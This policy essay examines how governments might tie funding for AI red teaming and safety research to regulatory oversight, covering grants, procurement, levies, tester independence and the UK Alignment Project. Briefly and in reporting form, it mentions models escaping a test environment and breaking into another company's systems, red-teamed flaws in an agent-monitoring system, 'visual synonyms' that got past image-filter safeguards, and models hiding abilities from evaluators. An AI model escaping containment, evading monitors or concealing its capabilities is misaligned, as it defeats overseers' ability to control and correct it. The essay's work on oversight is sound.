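# Tying public funding for AI red teaming and safety research to regulatory oversight

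## Red teaming, evaluation and the ways public money can be tied to them

Governments spend money on AI safety by funding research, testing advanced models or paying others to test them, and buying AI systems for their own departments. Tying that money to regulatory oversight means attaching a duty or supervision to it, so that a grant, contract or test result also affects what AI developers must do. For instance, a research council might require grant holders to share dangerous findings with a regulator, or a defence ministry might refuse to buy a model until an outside laboratory has tried to make it fail.

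Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are the most important companies here. Laws identify them by computing power, revenue or both. Few rules yet require anyone else to check their work. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where an instrument offers a choice. Outside testers mostly need the developer's invitation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which a developer either opts in to a test or commissions and pays for one, and sets the terms in both cases. Public funding could change who sets those terms, but much depends on how a government ties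 the money to testing.

### One test, from request to report

A government laboratory that wants to learn whether a new model would help an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computers can ask the developer for pre-deployment access, meaning access before the model's public release. The two sides agree on which version the laboratory will test, for how long, and with which safeguards in place (technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model). The choice of version affects what the laboratory can learn. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testing an early version without safeguards helps to show the underlying risk but not what customers will encounter. Testing the released product does show what customers encounter, but only after they have access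 to it.

The laboratory might start with an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out the steps for the most common kind, which is scored by software. The evaluators first define the exact ability they want to measure, such as exploiting a known type of weakness in a simulated network. They choose tasks and a scoring rule, then adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the question requires, because a low score from a badly prompted model is weak evidence of what it can do. Afterwards they read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, in case the model misread an instruction or subtly refused. The resulting measurement is the number of tasks the model completed,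 compared with the number completed by an earlier model or by a person with ordinary tools.

In red teaming, by contrast, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. A 2023 US executive order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In the hospital example, security specialists would spend days looking for wording that gets the model to help despite its safeguards. They would hand over the attacks that worked, with the prompts, the model's responses, and a severity rating and notes on that rating for each. Red teamers working on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that certain "visual synonyms" got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. A red team that finds nothing establishes much less, only that those testers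 failed in the time they had.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) urged the US standards agency NIST to distinguish types of red teaming, because practitioners used the term for many different techniques. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of safeguards and treats separately the sessions in which specialists judge how much a model would help a novice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put both under "expert red teaming" in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI wrote that paper before it took its present name in February 2025.

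According to the same UK AISI document, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while full expert red teaming can take several weeks. Studies that compare people using the model with people using only an internet search can also take several weeks. By a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so the more thorough tests conflict with launch schedules.

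The laboratory then writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it should disclose the system tested, the tools the model had, the methods and resources the testers used to draw out its abilities, and the checks they ran on the results. The laboratory sends the report to the developer and its own government. Whether anyone else reads it depends on the terms the two sides agreed at the start.

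Safety researchers might ask why an attack succeeded, whether a different training method would remove the weakness, or how to tell when a model is hiding an ability from its examiners. Their work produces methods or explanations, often useful for models that nobody has built yet, but it may not help anyone decide whether a particular model should go on sale next month.

None of this yet amounts to a safety certificate. UK AISI wrote in its first year that the science was too new to support one. The science has advanced since then, but Kalkar and colleagues still distinguish the criteria that an assessor can verify now from those that cannot be reliably measured.

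### Funders, testers, standard-setters and regulators

A funder pays for the work, a tester examines a system and reports, and a standard-setter decides what a sound test looks like or what a system must achieve to pass it. A regulator has legal power over the developer and, depending on the law, can demand information, order changes, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish testing from regulating by calling findings "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. Without a regulator to act on its findings, a tester can do little more than publish and persuade. AISI is in roughly that position, since it tests models and funds research without legal powers over developers.

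One body often holds several of these roles, partly because skilled testers are scarce. Many already work for the developers as staff or contractors, so a government that has assembled a team will want its advice on standards too. Some tests also draw on secret information about weapons or hostile states, which favours a public body. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, tests models, and a bill in Congress would have it develop evaluation standards as well. Private firms also combine roles. The security company Irregular sells red teaming to developers and governments, and its staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which discloses that its recommendations could expand the firm's market.

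The overlap creates conflicts of interest. A tester that wrote the standard has a reason to defend it. A regulator that relies on a developer's goodwill for early access may hesitate to offend that developer, which can lead to regulatory capture, where an overseer's decisions come to favour those it oversees. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore separate the people who write the rules, the testers, the body that licenses the testers and the administrator who holds the money. Their plan still houses the administrator inside the licensing body, though under separate governance, and they acknowledge that many of the institutions it needs do not exist yet. Staffing them would be a serious problem because the field is so short of qualified people.

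### Five ways to attach oversight to money

The simplest way to attach duties to public money is through grant conditions. The funder pays a university, a charity or a company for research, and the recipient agrees to duties such as publishing the results, following security rules or letting someone inspect the work. These duties bind only those who take the grant, and a frontier developer with ample capital can avoid them by not applying. Grant conditions are therefore likely to influence researchers more than the companies building the models.

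Conditions on purchases reach companies that want the government as a customer. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that organisations adopting AI include outside evaluation in their purchasing process, scoped to their intended use. A finding about one version in one setting should not automatically be applied to another. This makes purchase conditions precise but narrow. A ministry that has tested a model for sorting benefit claims has learned little about how hackers could misuse the same model. The influence of these conditions also depends on how much the vendor wants the sale.

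A government can instead pay a tester and arrange for the findings to reach a regulator. The developer receives no money that it could turn down, but this also means that funding conditions cannot bind it. The arrangement therefore needs a law that requires the developer to grant access and a regulator with the authority to act on the findings. Without these, the public pays for information that the developer is free to ignore.

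Governments can provide computing time, data and staff instead of cash. In their advice to NIST, Ee and colleagues recommended that developers give testers enough time, funding and computing power, but noted that this help might compromise the testers' independence. In a footnote, they proposed public funding or publicly provided computing as a remedy. A government could also offer developers its machines or data and legally require them to submit the resulting model for testing in return, though a company with enough computers of its own can decline such an offer as easily as a grant.

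Under compulsory payment, developers cannot opt out, because the law obliges them to pay for outside assessment through fees, a levy (a compulsory charge on an industry that pays for a public function) or an assessor's bill. Taxpayers do not supply this money, so it is public only in the loose sense that the state compels the payment and can decide who spends it. Several American proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that government would license to judge a developer's risk controls, depend on compulsory payment. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient and proposes that frontier companies voluntarily pool their money in a common fund. That fund would last only as long as the companies chose to contribute.

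### Who pays, who selects, who opens the door, who publishes, who can stop it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can decide for themselves how to test and what the results mean, and can report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. One can check an evaluation against this definition by asking who pays, who selects the evaluator, who controls access, who may publish, and who can end the arrangement.

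Paying testers attracts the most suspicion, but who chooses them may well matter more. A tester that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a company that chooses its tester can switch to a more lenient one. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on results, and some of its testers decline payment. This addresses the crudest form of the problem, but the company still chooses its testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists more remedies: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs.

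What testers can find depends on their access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits by the research organisation METR. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks red teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want more such visits, with access close to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues worry that assessors working inside the company will normalise evaluation on the developer's terms. A legal right of access would partly address that worry. The Future of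 Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules that would give evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the company's own employees have.

Under contract terms that OpenAI has released, testers must submit any publication for written approval, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published under these terms, but the terms do not limit its power of approval to those purposes. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive details. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

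The power to end an arrangement is the least visible of the five because it can have an effect without being used. Researchers who fear losing access have a reason to avoid awkward findings. Adan and colleagues account for this in their scoring. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, since the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from a technology company only in part. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small and drawn from published documents, and the result follows partly from how they define independence. Still, it suggests that a team's participation in an evaluation is a poor guide to whether it could continue without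 outside support.

OpenAI's published terms and the compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose differ on every one of the five questions.

| Question | Terms described by OpenAI | Fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer, in cash or model credits | Companies, through compulsory fees into a pool |
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer, by invitation | The fund's administrator; a company may object only over a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications |
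| Who controls access? | The developer | The evaluator lists its needs, the licensing body judges them, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
| Who may publish? | The tester, after the developer's written approval | Every evaluation yields a public statement; full findings go to the company and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court where corrective action is needed |
| Who can end it? | The developer, which need not invite the tester again | The licensing body, by withdrawing the evaluator's licence |

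### Buying knowledge and buying compliance

A grant to study how models conceal abilities during tests pays for knowledge, so the researcher owes honest work and a truthful account of the results, even if they are disappointing. When a contract clause requires a vendor to have its model tested every year, the money pays for compliance. Somebody has to check that the vendor complies, and the vendor has to face a penalty if it doesn't.

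Success is measured differently for knowledge and for compliance. Spending on knowledge can be judged by whether the findings are correct and usable, and by how much of the work would not have happened without the money. Security research offers a fairly clear case for this kind of spending, since Gekker and colleagues identify protective measures that no single company can justify commercially. Compliance can be judged by whether the duty changed how developers behaved.

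A single test can both produce knowledge and change a developer's conduct. OpenAI reports that its work with CAISI and AISI on frontier capabilities and biological-misuse safeguards led to concrete improvements in its systems. If so, public spending on knowledge changed a developer's conduct without a legal requirement. But this is OpenAI's own account, and fixes that a company is glad to make are weak evidence of how it would respond to a finding that delayed a launch.

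Compliance money has a different weakness, because it can enforce only what someone knows how to measure. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation will shrink to streamlined checklists. They would phase in duties as methods improve and let assessors report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Their proposed fund would also set aside grants for training and new methods, which would be reviewed separately from decisions about who gets a licence or an assignment. Otherwise, a tester hoping for a research grant might worry that a harsh report would hurt its chances.

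## Arguments for and against pairing public money with oversight

The first argument for public money is economic, but on its own it would justify research grants with no duties attached. Supporters of oversight also have to show that regulators need technical help and that developers would otherwise ignore some of the researchers' findings.

### Why companies underfund safety knowledge

In economics, a public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and which its maker cannot easily keep others from using. A published method for detecting hidden abilities in a model nearly fits this definition. If the method cost $20 million to develop and saved each of ten developers $5 million, they would save $50 million in total, but any one of them would lose money by paying for it alone. They could split the cost, but each would do best by letting the others pay and then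 using the method.

Harm to outsiders makes the shortfall worse, because a developer that stops its model from helping to cause a blackout mostly saves other people's money. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on earlier research on protecting infrastructure to add that a firm may choose not to invest in its own protection because it knows that other firms' failures can harm it anyway.

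Companies fix many faults without being told to. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects them to deal with chatbots that give bad customer service and driverless cars that crash, because customers complain and the companies fear liability. He expects them to neglect basic research into abilities that emerge unexpectedly, which is expensive and earns little in the short term. Defences against hostile states take years to build, and it may be unclear who is liable when many AI agents interact and something goes wrong. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, told the White House that some research would stay underfunded if only commercial incentives guided it, even though US firms had invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. Philanthropists fill part of the gap, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation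 considers their funding and scope too limited.

### What researchers would do with $10 million

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked which research would benefit most from extra money. Of the 515 researchers invited, many of whom had written papers in the areas under study, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

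Respondents chose fields they knew from a list covering 105 research areas, then rated two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic harm. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The areas were ranked by multiplying their average scores on the two statements.

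| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Securing supply chains and development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
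| Controlling access and hardening interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities. Respondents rated security engineering as important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise funders to spend sums below $10 million on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and test beds for interacting agents over the first two years. Larger coordinated programmes in cyber and infrastructure security would follow over two to five years. They also recommend training schemes and subsidised access to frontier models.

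The exact ranking deserves little weight. Three or four people put the top area first, and two of the fifteen areas presented as most promising fall below the survey's own cut-off for tractability. Researchers who rate their own fields also have a reason to think money would help, so it's unsurprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one direction both important and tractable. Support for work on hidden abilities is somewhat firmer, since sixteen people rated it. But nobody asked the respondents whether funding should come with regulatory duties.

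Ten million dollars for each of the fifteen most promising areas would total $150 million. For comparison, the foundation Open Philanthropy planned in 2025 to spend $40 million across 21 areas of safety research, an average of less than $2 million each.

Earlier advocates often asked for a fixed share of spending instead. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Kraprayoon, who also worked on the expert survey, suggests that US agencies could move 5 to 10 per cent of their AI research funds to security and assurance without waiting for new money.

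Fixed shares for safety spending are easy to campaign for, but their size depends on what the funder counts as safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* put robustness at about 6 per cent of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding, privacy at about 5 per cent, and interpretability and fairness at about 2 per cent each. Counting all four as safety gives a share of roughly 15 per cent, while counting only interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gives about 2 per cent. A company could meet much of a one-third rule by relabelling ordinary product reliability work as safety.

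### Whether a $10 billion programme could pay for itself

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, considered a much larger programme of $10 billion in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026). According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, so the programme would cost about three years of that budget. Kraprayoon's reallocation would raise between $165 million and $330 million a year from the same budget and take at least thirty years to reach $10 billion.

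Nobody can forecast the benefits of such a programme with much confidence, because they are accidents that would not happen. Break-even analysis avoids the need for a forecast by calculating how much harm the programme would have to prevent to cover a given cost. Readers can then judge whether that amount is plausible. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND researchers used this method to examine whether various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs could justify the investment.

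In the method's simplest form, a programme breaks even when N × L = C, where N is the number of incidents it prevents, L is the loss from each incident and C is the programme's cost. Jackson offers a possible value for L from 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure cost US firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. AI did not cause it, but Jackson treats such incidents as a guide to what AI accidents might cost.

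The following illustration, which is not a result of the RAND study, combines the $10 billion programme with Jackson's figures. If only the $5 billion in losses to US firms counts, the programme would have to prevent two incidents on the scale of CrowdStrike to break even. If the $13 billion in worldwide losses counts, a 77 per cent chance of preventing one incident would be enough. The programme would have to prevent more incidents if the losses would have come long after the spending. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a $5 billion loss ten years later is worth about $3.7 billion today, so the programme would have to prevent about 2.7 incidents.

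The threshold of two incidents over a decade or more depends on assumed losses of a size nobody has observed from AI, and assuming larger losses can make almost any programme look worthwhile. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, cutting the probability by one percentage point would cover the whole $10 billion, and no available method can measure a change that small. Jackson also relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are inevitable however good the safety devices are. If his argument applies to AI, research might prevent fewer incidents than its supporters hope, and some of the money would be better spent preparing for recovery.

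The calculation also assumes that developers use the researchers' findings. If they adopt only half of the useful ones, research that could prevent four incidents will prevent only two. Oversight could improve the return on research by raising the rate of adoption. A break-even result for research alone therefore does not settle whether governments should attach duties to it.

### From findings to changed conduct

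Regulators have to judge developers' claims before acting on them. If a developer reports that its model gives no meaningful help to someone planning a cyberattack, officials without technical training can confirm that the report exists and that the right person signed it, but they cannot tell whether the tests were hard enough or whether better prompts would have drawn out more ability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can also have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards. A rule that depends on measured ability therefore increases the need for people who can check the measurement.

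Public research money can train testers, develop their methods and connect them with funders. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on research into systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, for uses where failure would be dangerous. Working groups set up by CAISI, the testing centre, would inform the spending and plan research on how to evaluate the systems. This would give CAISI a say in which measurements researchers develop, but the proposal commits a large sum to one technical approach.

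Technical staff can check developers' safety work only if they have access to it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that neither the US government nor independent researchers could validate developers' internal red teaming, because the companies did not release reproducible evaluations. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. According to the paper, few had kept the promise almost a year later, and several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. Klyman and colleagues do not name these companies and were campaigning for legislation, but if their account is accurate, more research grants alone would not have given outsiders access.

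Proposals to pair funding with testing go back at least to June 2023, when Matheny, RAND's president, recommended both public research prizes and red-team tests before release to the House science committee. He warned that a major AI accident could cause the United States to lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power.

Public support may also help smaller developers afford regulatory duties. Much of an evaluation's cost is the same whatever the company's size. A $1 million assessment would take 10 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $10 million, but 0.01 per cent at one earning $10 billion. Without help, the smaller company might leave the market or avoid the rule. Jackson reproduces Lewis Branscomb's 2006 list of policies for protecting infrastructure, which includes tax or financial benefits to reduce the cost of required investments.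 Computing time or a shared test facility could serve the same purpose for AI. The argument is limited, though, because laws aimed at frontier developers already exempt most small companies.

### Who should pay, and whether the money adds anything

Many people would say developers should pay for all AI red teaming and safety research themselves. A company that profits from a risky product should pay to control the risk, just as a factory should pay to clean its waste water. If taxpayers cover the cost, the product becomes artificially cheap and the company makes more of it than it should. This objection to public funding is especially strong for frontier developers, whose revenues are much larger than most public safety budgets.

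The argument that developers should pay for safety work is convincing for routine tests of their own products, because they create the need for the tests and can afford them. It is weaker for research on shared methods, because the company that pays captures only part of the benefit and its rivals can wait for the results. Governments could still recover the cost of that research from the industry through a levy. Developers can also fund testing without choosing the testers or paying them directly. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when a central pool paid them and the companies did not choose them.

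Public money might also replace private spending, an effect economists call crowding out. A company with its own safety team could leave a problem to publicly funded academics and move its staff to product development. The government would count the grant as new safety research even though the total had barely changed. Public funding can therefore have low additionality, meaning that much of the research would have happened without it.

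Suppose a $10 billion programme leads companies to cut $4 billion of their own safety research. Safety research then grows by only $6 billion, and each additional dollar has to prevent about $1.67 of harm for taxpayers to break even. The companies can spend the $4 billion they saved on something else, so taxpayers have in effect subsidised whatever the companies choose to do with it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation reply that grants from the US National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because public discoveries in biology can make private drug development more profitable, which gives companies a reason to spend more. Companies have less reason to add their own money to develop better tests for dangerous AI abilities, since such tests might delay a launch.

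Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems, and the companies would get early access to the results and full commercial rights. This could attract companies that would ignore an ordinary grant, but it also risks paying for work they would have done anyway, since customers already demand solutions to deployment problems. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring companies to maintain their existing safety spending and by choosing problems outside their product plans. Officials would then have to check what counts as safety spending, and companies could relabel other work as safety work, as they could under a fixed-share rule.

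### Independent research and voluntary access

Some researchers would object to the pairing even if the money clearly added to existing funding. When a grant serves a regulator's needs, applicants learn to propose work that produces a usable test within the regulator's timetable. They may avoid questions whose answers could embarrass the agency, or theoretical questions that officials don't know how to use. Developers may also stop talking frankly to academics who have to pass findings to an enforcement body. In the expert survey, respondents who wanted more funding for monitoring AI agents preferred monitoring regimes outside direct government control, because the same tools could be used for surveillance.

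The survey results illustrate the danger of a short timetable. Theoretical work came near the bottom of a ranking based on measurable progress within two years. The low ranking might reflect its real value, but the time limit would also have counted against good long-term research. A regulator that allocated its entire budget by this ranking could underfund the work that later tests depend on.

These are good reasons to keep some grants free of regulatory aims. A funder can still require researchers to publish their methods and report any immediate danger, while letting them choose their questions and reach their own conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues' plan to review research grants separately from testing assignments would help. Work commissioned to inform a regulatory decision needs a closer connection to oversight, and researchers should know about that connection before they accept the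 money.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that legally required access could turn out worse than what a trusted government laboratory already gets. A developer's engineers know which settings bring out a model's abilities, which internal tools matter and where earlier tests failed. A willing company can explain all this informally and let a tester see a model months before release. If the law compels access, the company's lawyers may provide only what the law lists, and legislators write that list before they know what the next model will be like.

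Voluntary cooperation can plausibly work while the company and tester both expect to benefit. Kraprayoon's consortium depends on this because it offers commercial benefits in return for access. Cooperation becomes less reliable when a finding could delay a launch or expose the company to legal action. Even in the voluntary investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, outside researchers could not query the model involved. A law could require a minimum level of access in serious cases and still let developers offer more. Testers might lose some informal help, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer's goodwill in those cases.

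### Could testing make an unsafe product look safe?

Testing can do harm when buyers mistake it for approval. A developer might announce that a government laboratory examined its model, without mentioning that the laboratory had only a week and tested for only two kinds of misuse. Hospitals and ministries might then relax their own checks. The developer would gain a reputation for safety at public expense, and the government would have a reason to defend a model it had appeared to endorse. If this happened often enough, the programme could leave people less safe even if it found real flaws.

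AI is especially open to this problem because governments have not agreed on what counts as safe enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which the first risk analyses established accepted thresholds during the Cold War. No comparable thresholds exist for AI, and the article calls for democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable. Until someone sets a threshold, a test can show that one model is more dangerous than another but not that either is acceptable, and a developer that says its model passed may have chosen the pass mark itself.

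Supporters of testing often argue that it is good for business. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market without adequate review would scare away customers. But most customers cannot tell a thorough review from a superficial one, so a weak test might increase sales almost as much as a strong one.

The usual reply is that silence would be worse, because developers already advertise the results of their own tests. A government laboratory can refuse to issue a seal of approval, state plainly in its published report what it did not test, and forbid companies to present participation as endorsement. These measures would help expert buyers more than the general public, who will mostly see a headline. They also require the laboratory to control its own publications, because a tester that needs the developer's permission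 to correct a misleading advertisement has little protection against this kind of misuse.

### Legal protection as a cheap form of support

Some independent researchers need permission more than money. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much safety research. A researcher who got a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions could lose the account they needed to continue. Researchers also feared liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted material. Academics with connections to the companies could often work anyway, but thousands of others might decide not to take the risk.

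A safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action or a ban if they act in good faith and follow set rules. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Klyman and colleagues proposed adding generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would have protected research on social media. They considered a copyright exemption insufficient on its own because researchers could still face claims under the computer fraud law. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists safe harbours and properly structured disclosure programmes among the improvements that could come soon.

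The public cost would be small, since the government mainly has to write and enforce the rules. Klyman and colleagues would add bug bounties, or payments for reporting flaws. Congress had already told the Defense Department to create a bounty programme for the large AI models it was adopting, but only for security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues wanted the programme to cover unsafe behaviour as well, and defence contracts to allow for participation where appropriate. The government would then be tying a modest payment to a condition on a much larger purchase.

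Companies reasonably worry that protection for researchers could be abused. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a published attack could help criminals before the developer fixes the weakness. Klyman and colleagues answer that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and the protection would cover only research that follows strict rules. This claim goes too far, since less capable criminals may learn of a flaw only from the publication. Requiring researchers to report dangerous flaws privately and give the developer time to respond would reduce the danger, provided the developer could not use the delay to suppress the finding.

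A safe harbour would let many more people examine products already on sale. It would not pay their salaries or give them access to unreleased models, a company's internal systems or its safety records. Governments that want outsiders to examine those still have to fund testers and either negotiate access or require it by law.

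## Public grants for safety research: the UK Alignment Project and comparable programmes

The UK's Alignment Project is one of the larger grant programmes for AI safety. It funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control as they grow more capable. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the project, but companies, charities and other governments supply some of the money.

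### Sixty projects in eight countries

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the funded projects are in eight countries.

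Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the sixty projects, the average was about £450,000. According to the programme's home page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checking component to act as little as possible on goals of its own. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI. One of their questions is whether designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and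 forgets, which employers cannot do with human staff.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This might let developers predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach, and steer it towards a safer one. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, so a safety grant might also help companies build stronger models more cheaply.

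DIGIT, a technology news site, called the fund's £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. That comparison is a little unfair for theoretical work, which mostly needs money for salaries, but fairer for experiments on large models. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, the fund is worth about $36 million, slightly less than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on safety research in 2025. It could fund the expert survey's two-year programmes in only three research areas.

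### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants began with an expression of interest of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria, all of which a proposal had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionable results and the team's ability to deliver. To count as actionable, a proposal needed clear outputs, a plausible route to use and some consideration of what industry or regulators need.

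AISI's "research sponsors" reviewed these first proposals. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their plans and budgets with a sponsor before submitting a full application. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, in case they favoured proposals they had helped to write. A selection board then made the funding decisions.

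The separation protects the second stage, but AISI rejected most applicants at the first, before the independent panel saw their proposals. It shortlisted about one application in eight, and about six in ten of those won a grant. AISI had planned to finish the first stage about a week after the deadline, which would leave little time to understand an unfamiliar idea among 800 proposals. Applicants rejected at this stage got no individual feedback.

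### What a researcher agrees to

DSIT publishes the standard agreement for the projects it funds itself, while other members of the coalition may set different terms. Researchers funded by DSIT have no general duty to get approval before publishing, and they can charge publication costs to the grant. They must acknowledge the department's support and not disclose its confidential information.

The definition of confidential information includes anything the two sides develop during the project. But the duty of secrecy covers only information that belongs to the government, and researchers own what they produce, so they should be free to publish ordinary results. Ownership might be harder to settle if an AISI scientist contributed to the work.

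Researchers with other funders can't assume the same freedom to publish. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project. For-profit companies might receive venture capital, and their investors might want to keep commercially sensitive results private. AISI advised applicants to check with the funder before releasing anything.

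Researchers keep the intellectual property, but DSIT receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use and publish the material and to license it to others in support of other projects. If a grant produced a good test for deceptive behaviour, DSIT could pass it to a regulator, a foreign institute or a developer without asking the researcher again.

Recipients may not take on work that could conflict with their duties under the agreement, and they must have procedures for handling actual or perceived bias. The agreement has no special rule about AI developers, so a professor who consults for one could presumably comply by managing the connection. DSIT has more control over outside funding. Recipients must report any outside contribution to the project before using it, and DSIT can refuse to let them accept it. It could stop a developer from funding a project partway through, but it has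 no duty to do so.

The grant may not pay for lobbying, including attempts to influence regulation. Researchers can still answer public consultations, give evidence to parliamentary committees and offer independent advice to government. A grant holder can therefore argue for stricter rules in any of these permitted ways.

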